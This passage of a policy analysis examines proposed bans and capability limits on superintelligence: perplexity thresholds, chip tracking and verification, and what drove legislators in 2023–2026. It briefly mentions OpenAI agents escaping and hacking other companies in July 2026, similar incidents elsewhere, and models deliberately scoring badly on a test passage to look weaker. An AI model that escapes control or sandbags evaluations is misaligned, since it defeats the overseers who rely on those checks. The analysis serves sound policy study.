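OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different measure on 30 November 2026. They wanted the laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to revise those limits over time. Before passing each limit, a laboratory would have to show its safeguards were adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

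Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that might come next. For each position, the tester notes the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that really did come next. For a passage of *n* tokens:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a passage has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 4, the same average uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model might have given each token a probability of 1/2, for a perplexity of 2. Because better models have lower perplexity, a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity, and a laboratory would need permission to go below it.

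A perplexity threshold is useful to regulators because developers can measure perplexity while a model is still in training, before it can do much damage. Unlike a limit on computation, the threshold also accounts for better training methods.

Perplexity does not measure how far AI exceeds people. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) found that people predict text worse than even fairly small language models, which nobody would call superintelligent. Someone would still have to work out which perplexity corresponds to which dangerous ability. The laboratories would also have to agree on the test passage and how to split it into tokens, because both affect the score.

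Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he objected that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks.

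The last objection is the most serious for anyone trying to write a ban, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. A laboratory that had reached the limit could therefore keep making its model more dangerous without breaking the agreement. A developer could also make a model look weaker by having it predict the test passage badly on purpose. Perplexity could still be useful alongside tests of specific abilities, as a warning that a new model is likely to be much stronger than the last one.

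Any fixed limit might also not last long. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), the evaluation group METR analysed OpenAI's records of how well its models predict the company's own code. It calculated that loss, a measure of prediction error, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

### Would a ban forbid useful AI?

ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, called the American bill a "profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families, while many of the worst risks were still speculative. Castro did not analyse the definition, but his objection depends on it, because a ban would prevent these benefits only if it covered the systems that would provide them.

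Casar replied that the bill would not pause all AI, and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs too. His reply holds up well for specialised systems. During the Lords debate in January, Lord Tarassenko described a Google DeepMind scale that separates narrow AI, for one kind of task, from general AI. On that scale AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is already superhuman, according to the Parallel Parliament transcript. AlphaFold would still be legal under the American definition because it does only one thing, and under the British one because it cannot defeat the state.

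Casar's reply is weaker for general models. The pause would stop work on any model above 10²⁵ operations, including models that doctors and scientists would use. The permanent ban would also forbid a general system that was better than people at medical research and most other tasks. Castro wants such systems because they could do so much, which is also why Sobel wants to ban them. Sobel told MPs that a superintelligence would be an entity able to improve and copy itself and to resist being shut down, not "a tool that we can leverage", Pinsent Masons reports. They disagree about whether anyone could keep control of such a system, and a more precise definition would not settle that.

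### Would stopping alone help rivals?

Lord Markham thought superintelligence was probably a winner-takes-all technology and feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would develop it first. ITIF makes a similar argument about China, which it expects to keep working on it whatever the United States does.

One reply to Markham is that a country that won the race to build a superintelligence it couldn't control would endanger itself as well as everyone else. Lord Hunt told the House of Lords that no country, including China and the United States, had an interest in losing control of its military systems or infrastructure. But this does not fully answer Markham, because an uncontrolled superintelligence built in Pyongyang would be just as dangerous to Britain as one built in London. Stopping in London would only help if it persuaded others to stop or gave researchers more time.

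The leaders of two major laboratories have said they would slow down if others did. Dario Amodei said in February 2026 that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries slowed down too, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, and Demis Hassabis had said much the same at Davos. Because of that condition, their remarks support an international agreement but not a national ban.

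Both bills would require their governments to seek an international ban, but neither would make the domestic ban wait for one. Treaties often take effect only after enough countries have joined. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, entered into force 180 days after the 65th country ratified it. A bill could likewise have its ban take effect only once China and the United States had both accepted it. That would answer much of Markham's objection, but it would also let either country delay the ban indefinitely.

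The objection is strongest against the American bill, because rivals would eventually catch up with a country that kept a permanent ban, whatever its lead. It matters less in Britain, because American and Chinese laboratories could continue their work under a British ban. Such a ban would therefore hold back less of the world's progress than an American one, and would also prevent less of the danger.

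### Could anyone detect a violation?

Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable but did not explain why to the Lords. Lord Patel also thought moratoriums would not work. Markham argued that a moratorium would be unenforceable because building a superintelligence would take far fewer resources than building nuclear weapons and would be much easier to hide.

A rough calculation shows how much hardware a secret project would need. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In practice a long training run might achieve 40 percent of that. For a model at the American bill's threshold, the computing time would be:

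10²⁵ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 290,000 chip-days

A developer could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in 100 days with about 2,900 chips, which would draw roughly four megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. Al-Qaeda would struggle to get and run that many chips, but a country could hide them in an ordinary data centre. Frontier training runs are much larger. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 29,000 chips and 40 megawatts over the same period, which is harder to conceal.

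The supply of these chips is also unusually concentrated. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A few governments could therefore track new chips from the factory. Inspectors looking for secret nuclear programmes lack this advantage because many countries can mine uranium.

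Experience with export controls is less encouraging. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smuggling goes unreported, but even the low end is more than three times the number of chips the calculation requires. Governments would have to get much better at tracking chips before they could rely on tracking.

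Hardware limits also become less effective as training methods improve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could get the same performance two years later with an eighth of the computation, or about 360 of those chips. A threshold would have to keep falling and would eventually cover ordinary research computers.

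*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes in some detail six largely independent methods countries could use to check on each other. They include security features built into the chips, separate devices that monitor how the chips are used, and programmes for whistleblowers. A country that defeated one method might still be caught by another. But many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them, so governments could not install the system next year.

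*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the proposal closest to a ban. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and inspect how they are used. They would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Prohibiting this research addresses the problem of improving methods, but research is much harder to monitor than a data centre because a few people can do some of it with ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues believe the plan would be technically sufficient if countries carried it out now, but concede that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will is missing.

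Arms treaties offer some support for both sides. Hunt pointed to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which more than 98 percent of the world's countries have ratified. In 2023, its inspectors confirmed that members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Yet Syria used chemical weapons after joining. Members can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, but none did in the convention's first 25 years. ControlAI uses the same term for the inspections in its draft.

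The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a more worrying comparison because it has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme for years after joining. Large training runs are more like chemical weapons because they need equipment that inspectors can find and count, but research on better training methods is more like biology, which can be done in small laboratories and has many legitimate uses.

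Tarassenko's claim that a ban would be "unenforceable" is therefore too strong for a ban within one country. The American government knows which companies build frontier models and made Anthropic withdraw two of them within days in June 2026. British officials could inspect DeepMind's offices if Parliament gave them the power. His claim is much stronger for an international moratorium, because governments have not yet built the means to verify one. They could probably build a system to detect large training runs if the United States and China both wanted it, but it would be much less likely to detect a small project using better methods.

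### Who would decide that superintelligence was safe?

The superintelligence statement does not specify who would judge whether there is "broad scientific consensus". That could be a serious problem, because AI researchers disagree about much more basic questions. Tarassenko told the Lords that Geoffrey Hinton thought superintelligence could be close, while Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner, thought it was a long way off and would not come from language models. If a handful of dissenters could prevent a consensus, the conditional ban might become permanent.

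The usual way to deal with this is to let an institution decide. A company with a new drug, for example, has to give the medicines regulator evidence, and officials decide whether it is good enough without waiting for every pharmacologist to agree. The charters in the American bill would presumably work like this for advanced AI below superintelligence, and a legislature could extend the same procedure to superintelligence.

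An international ban could separate the scientific question from the political one. Lord Clement-Jones praised the Montreal Protocol for how quickly countries agreed to it, but its use of scientists is at least as relevant. Expert panels assess the ozone layer at least every four years, and the member governments then decide whether to change the rules. The UN's new scientific panel on AI could do the assessment, and governments could vote on whether to lift the ban. Votes in national legislatures would also be a reasonable but imperfect test of strong public buy-in, the statement's other condition.

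Neither bill includes such a procedure. The sponsors avoided the question of who judges consensus by leaving out the condition, so only Congress or Parliament could lift the ban.

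## How much of this did the two documents cause?

The pause letter probably sped up some official responses in the spring of 2023, most clearly in Brussels, but governments had already begun several of the policies that its organisers later listed as progress. The superintelligence statement had fewer visible effects. An American bill quoted it and a few British peers repeated its wording, but ControlAI's lobbying explains more of what happened in Westminster, and the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 explains more of the timing in Washington.

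### Signs of influence

Nobody can observe what governments would have done in 2023 without the pause letter, so any estimate of its influence rests on indirect evidence. Government actions that came before a document was published can't have been responses to it. Action soon after publication suggests influence, but other events in the same weeks could also have alarmed officials.

An explicit citation is stronger evidence of influence because it shows that the official has at least come across the document, although politicians also cite authorities to support decisions they have already made. A policy that matches a document's request is evidence of influence only if the request was unusual. Many people who worried about AI in 2023 wanted audits, so a government that introduced them could have got the idea elsewhere. A six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 would be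 better evidence, because far fewer people wanted one.

It is hardest to know what governments would have done anyway. The best guide is what they had announced before the document came out.

In the first six months after the pause letter, at least six official proceedings or public texts by legislators in Washington, London and Brussels named or quoted it: a White House briefing, two British written answers, the MEPs' letter, the Senate Judiciary hearing and a Lords debate. At least two did the same for the superintelligence statement in its first six months: the Lords debate of 29 January 2026 and Sanders's data centre bill. These totals count each proceeding or text once and leave out speakers, such as Ben Lake, who used the statement's wording without naming it. A full search of Hansard and the Congressional Record would probably raise both. The letter also had an advantage because it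 asked governments to step in, and journalists could ask officials whether they would.

### Claims of credit in 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) credited the letter with having "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". The press release said that the EU had since strengthened its draft AI Act, Congress had held hearings on large-scale risks, and the White House had called emergency meetings. Its only evidence that the letter caused these events was that they came after it. Gary Marcus, one of the signatories it quoted, complained of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action".

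Aguirre was more careful on the letter's first anniversary. He welcomed Biden's executive order, the Bletchley Declaration and the AI Act, but did not say that the letter had caused them. He also conceded that the companies had, if anything, sped up.

The AI Act is the institute's strongest evidence of influence, because the Parliament's two lead negotiators were among the MEPs who explicitly responded to the letter within three weeks. But the member states had already added provisions on general-purpose AI to their version of the Act in December 2022, almost four months before the letter, so the law would very likely have covered models like GPT-4 without it. The letter may have made those rules stricter or drawn the negotiators' attention to loss of control over AI.

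The claim about Congress is weaker. Committees in both chambers held hearings on AI on 8 March 2023, three weeks before the letter became public. At the Judiciary hearing in May, nobody mentioned the letter until near the end, which suggests it was not the reason for the hearing. The reporting rule in Biden's order resembles the letter's request for oversight of large stocks of computing power, but Jason Matheny, who opposed the pause, had recommended much the same rule to senators.

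The British government announced a task force on foundation models in March 2023, about two weeks before the letter came out. One of the task force's original purposes was to build up Britain's own AI industry. It turned towards safety that summer and later became the AI Safety Institute. The letter could have influenced the shift to safety, but not the decision to create the task force.

### ChatGPT and the other statement

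OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had an estimated 100 million users about two months later. GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023. Legislators could try ChatGPT themselves, so they did not need an open letter to notice it. Richard Blumenthal opened the May hearing by playing a speech written by ChatGPT and read by software that imitated his voice.

The letter was partly a result of these releases, since it used GPT-4 to define the pause. Without ChatGPT, it would probably have attracted much less attention, if anyone had written it at all. ChatGPT would still have led every parliament in Europe and North America to discuss AI if the letter had not appeared, but officials might have talked more about jobs, copyright and cheating in schools than about keeping AI under control.

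A junior minister responded to the pause letter by saying that it was not aimed at any government. The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction on 30 May 2023. Rishi Sunak shared it and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully" at it. On 7 June, he announced the summit that he later held at Bletchley Park.

Given the timing, the May statement is more likely than the pause letter to have prompted the summit. But Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, and all three signed the statement, so he may have been acting on what they told him in person. The MEPs had also asked for a summit in April, in their reply to the pause letter, but there is no sign that Sunak took the idea from them.

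This comparison counts somewhat against the idea that proposing a ban helps get a problem onto the agenda. The May statement proposed no remedy, and the prime minister received it more warmly than the pause letter. Its signatories are an obvious alternative explanation, because a prime minister is likely to listen when the heads of three leading laboratories say their own products could be catastrophic. Those executives would be very unlikely to have signed a demand to stop their own work.

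The pause letter may still have had an indirect effect by making it easier for people to speak up two months later, when the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk was published. The researcher who suggested the one-sentence format wanted a broader consensus than a longer letter could attract.

### What the signatories hoped for

Most of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed wanted attention more than a pause, so attention is a fairer measure of the letter's success than legislation. Some thought the letter would give companies an excuse to be cautious. Alessandro Perilli, who ran a British research firm, called the letter "the only way to attract the attention that we have attracted", including from regulators. Most interviewees did not share the fear of an apocalyptic outcome expressed in the letter and worried more about misinformation, fraud or job losses.

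That study is good evidence of what some signatories wanted, but not of what the letter achieved. The interviews took place within about two months of the letter, and the people judging the letter's effect had signed it. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought companies had probably slowed down a little, but admitted it was impossible to know.

Experiments suggest that warnings of this kind can change what people worry about. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three, with 10,800 participants in all, in which people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. However, the participants were members of the public, and the headlines were not specifically about the pause letter. The letter's own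 effect on news coverage would be harder to measure, because GPT-4 came out two weeks before the letter and Geoffrey Hinton left Google a month after it to warn about AI.

### ControlAI's head start

ControlAI was lobbying British politicians long before the superintelligence statement appeared. It held its first briefing in September 2024 and began the systematic effort that November, according to *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* by García Martínez, who ran the briefings. In October 2024, ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years, so the group cannot have got the idea of a ban from the 2025 statement.

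By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to politicians and the rest only to their staff. MPs made up 42 percent of the total and peers 35 percent. Most of the others belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

ControlAI asked politicians to sign a text calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, but not for a ban. Some of its wording comes from the Center for AI Safety's warning of May 2023, including the phrase about making the risk of extinction "a global priority". Staff and MPs who saw the text early predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed, 93 of them at Westminster.

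García Martínez writes that the briefings moved on to discussing a prohibition as politicians came to understand the danger. One politician interrupted an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" After that, García Martínez began offering specific next steps earlier in briefings.

Alex Sobel followed a similar path. In December 2025 he was asking for regulation. In March 2026 he proposed amending the government's cyber security bill to let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and 11 MPs from three parties backed it. By September he was presenting ControlAI's bill to ban superintelligence. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel explained the bill by citing OpenAI's escaped agents and the coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians, but he mentioned neither of the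 Future of Life Institute's documents.

The superintelligence statement could still have helped ControlAI recruit politicians, who find it easier to support a cause that famous people have endorsed, but the available numbers show no jump. ControlAI had just over 100 supporters by December 2025, having gained about eight a month in its first year, and added roughly 25 more by early May, or five a month. Monthly figures for autumn 2025 would be a better test of whether the statement helped.

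lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, compares the campaign with eight others and judges it among the fastest in recent British politics. The assessment comes from members of a community that works with ControlAI, as they disclose. They credit the group with recruiting about 94 politicians a year, against 45 for Zero Hour, a climate campaign. But Zero Hour's count includes only Westminster, where ControlAI gained about 70 a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months, although it had a much better-known cause.

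According to lgonza, almost half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting, which is impressive for an unfamiliar subject. But politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more open to persuasion than those who decline, so the same briefing might not work as well on the rest of Parliament.

Ministers had at least 530 AI-related meetings with the AI industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI, according to lgonza. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, but the imbalance may help explain why the ban gained support from backbenchers but not from the government.

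Some of the politicians involved had other reasons to act. Lord Fairfax, who opened the first of the Lords debates in January 2026, had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023. Baroness Berger, who was leading ControlAI's campaign by July 2026, told Fortune (2026) that Britain was completely reliant on American and Chinese AI models, a worry about economic dependence that a ban would not solve. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, 63 British politicians signed a separate letter from the campaign group PauseAI.

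Outside Britain, the two organisations' efforts overlap. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) says the group's work led to hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute testified there, so it would be hard to tell which organisation had influenced a legislator who attended.

### From data centres to a ban

Among legislators, the two documents' influence is easiest to trace in Bernie Sanders. In his Senate speech of February 2026, he warned that superintelligent AI could escape human control and promised a bill to stop the building of data centres. But according to the Congressional Record, he named neither document and relied instead on Hinton and on researchers he had met in California.

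A month later, Sanders quoted both documents in the draft of his data centre bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026). The draft opens with a list of reasons for the law, including a long passage from the pause letter, the superintelligence statement's demand in full, and warnings from Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and Bill Gates. But Sanders cited the documents in support of a halt to data centre construction, which neither had proposed.

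The pause letter also seems to have shaped Sanders's language. In an August letter to AI companies, reported in Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026), he described AI as "a technology that nobody can fully understand, predict or control". The 2023 pause letter had warned of digital minds that no one can "understand, predict, or reliably control". Tegmark had also spoken on a panel with Sanders where speakers cited the 2023 letter, according to Citizen Portal, a website that summarises public meetings.

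The office of Sen. Bernie Sanders justified his and Greg Casar's September ban by citing the escape of OpenAI's agents, which the company had disclosed in July, and similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta. It mentioned neither document. The newsletter Narativ quotes Sanders calling the OpenAI incident "a wake-up call for the Congress and the American people".

He had described his fear of superintelligence to the Senate five months before the incident, so the incident cannot have caused it. It can explain why he moved from data centres to a ban within about six weeks of OpenAI's disclosure. He may have taken the idea of prohibiting superintelligence itself from the superintelligence statement, since he had quoted that demand in March. However, he left out both of the statement's conditions for lifting the ban.

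Other members of Congress reacted to the same incident without proposing a ban. Two days after the disclosure, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office, describes a bill that would require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their models and let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action. Lieu had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023. Few people can write and agree on such a bill in two days, so its sponsors had probably prepared much of it beforehand. This is close to what Kingdon described, where an incident gives sponsors a reason to bring forward a proposal they already have.

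### Calls from inside the industry

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces the summer's interest in a slowdown to a series of company disclosures. In April, Anthropic revealed that its Claude Mythos model had found security flaws that experts had missed for nearly two decades. On 4 June, it became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide, and said Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its internal code. OpenAI made its own disclosure in July. This account does not mention the superintelligence statement.

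Faster progress is probably the most important of these causes, because the others depend on it. Agents could not have hacked other companies in 2023, when the best models could barely complete a long task by themselves. Fewer employees of AI companies would have asked for a slowdown if their own systems had been doing less of the work.

More than 1,200 of those employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July (Nolan, 2026). Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, in case a slowdown became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate pause, and a government could grant their whole request without prohibiting anything.

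Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording, and told reporters that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down. In 2023 he had told the Senate that a fixed-length pause made no sense. That objection would not apply to the new proposal, which sets no dates.

The wording of later official statements suggests industry influence. António Guterres's phrase "responsible pacing" sounds much more like the employees' letter than the call for a prohibition. China's foreign ministry and the leaders who signed the Nordic appeal were also responding, at least partly, to company executives.

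The company leaders may have had mixed motives. A slowdown that covers everyone would protect a leading laboratory from rivals, and a request for tools is easier for a company to accept than a ban on the product it is trying to build. Officials still had reason to take the warnings seriously, because people with a lot of money at stake in AI were asking for limits on it.

### Did public opinion help?

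Either document might also have influenced officials through voters. Polls since 2023 have found majorities for a pause or a ban, but the size of the majority depends on the question.

On 3 April 2023, YouGov, a polling company, asked Americans about a six-month pause. It first told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter citing "profound risks to society and humanity", and 69 percent supported a pause. Eleven days later, Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked with less leading wording and included a neutral answer. Support was 51 percent, with 25 percent opposed and 20 percent neutral. The public is unlikely to have changed its mind that much in 11 days, so most of the 18-point gap probably comes from the wording and the answer options.

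Later polls on superintelligence came from groups that want stricter limits on AI. The AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, commissioned one in September 2023, and ControlAI commissioned one in Britain in January 2025. The Future of Life Institute ran its own just before it published the superintelligence statement.

| Date | Sponsor | Sample | Question | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
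| April 2023 | YouGov | 20,810 American adults | Six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, after a description of the letter | 69% |
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | 2,444 American adults | Pause on certain kinds of AI research, with a neutral answer available | 51% |
| September 2023 | AI Policy Institute | 1,118 Americans | Regulation should actively prevent superintelligence | 63% |
| January 2025 | ControlAI | 2,344 British adults | Ban on developing AI smarter than humans | 60% |
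| September–October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | 2,000 American adults | No superhuman AI until proven safe and controllable, or none ever | 64% |

The 64 percent in the last poll combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it once someone had proved it safe, so it overstates support for a permanent ban. The superintelligence statement is closer to the second position, and the Sanders–Casar bill is closer to the first. Support was slightly higher for oversight of AI companies, an even milder measure. In the newsletter that announced the statement, the Future of Life Institute reported that nearly 70 percent of American voters thought such oversight was very or extremely important.

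Almost two-thirds of Americans already wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence in September 2023, two years before the statement came out, so the statement did not create this majority. Congress did nothing to act on that view in those two years.

Research on whether polls change legislators' votes is mixed. In 2008, the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled voters in New Mexico about a spending proposal and sent each district's results to a random half of the state's House members. Those members were more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. In later field experiments, Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered American elected officials information about opinion in their districts on several issues. Few of the officials looked at it, and it did not make their beliefs about their voters more accurate. The results probably differ partly because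 the New Mexico legislators were about to vote on the question. No legislature has yet come close to voting on a ban on superintelligence.

Pressure from individual voters seems to have had a small effect in Britain. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians and journalists through its website, and lgonza reports an estimate that these produced between five and ten of the 125 signatures, or at most one per 1,000 emails. Meetings with ControlAI's staff won over about half of the politicians who attended.

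### The explanations compared

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | The MEPs answered it by name within three weeks; American and British officials responded to questions about it; Sanders quoted it in 2026 | Work on the AI Act and the British task force had already begun; no government adopted the pause |
| ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2022–2023 | They came first, and the letter itself refers to GPT-4; Congress held AI hearings before the letter | They explain interest in AI in general better than interest in losing control of it |
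| Center for AI Safety's statement, May 2023 | Sunak responded personally and announced a summit eight days later; ControlAI reused its wording | Sunak had met three of its main signatories the week before |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Sanders's draft data centre bill quoted it; Baroness Foster cited it in the Lords | Sobel and the Sanders–Casar announcement did not mention it; a majority of Americans already held similar views |
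| ControlAI's campaign, from 2024 | It briefed Sobel's colleagues for a year before the statement and wrote the British bill | Its supporters signed a call for regulation, not a ban; most figures come from the group or its allies |
| Faster AI progress, 2026 | The July incident and the industry's warnings both depended on it | It does not explain why some legislators chose a ban and most chose something milder |
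| OpenAI agent incident, July 2026 | Sobel, Sanders and Casar cited it; the Kill Switch Act followed within two days | Sanders and ControlAI had feared superintelligence long before |
| Calls from company leaders and employees, 2026 | Guterres also spoke of pacing; China's foreign ministry was asked about the executives' calls | They asked for a slower pace or the tools to achieve one, not a ban |
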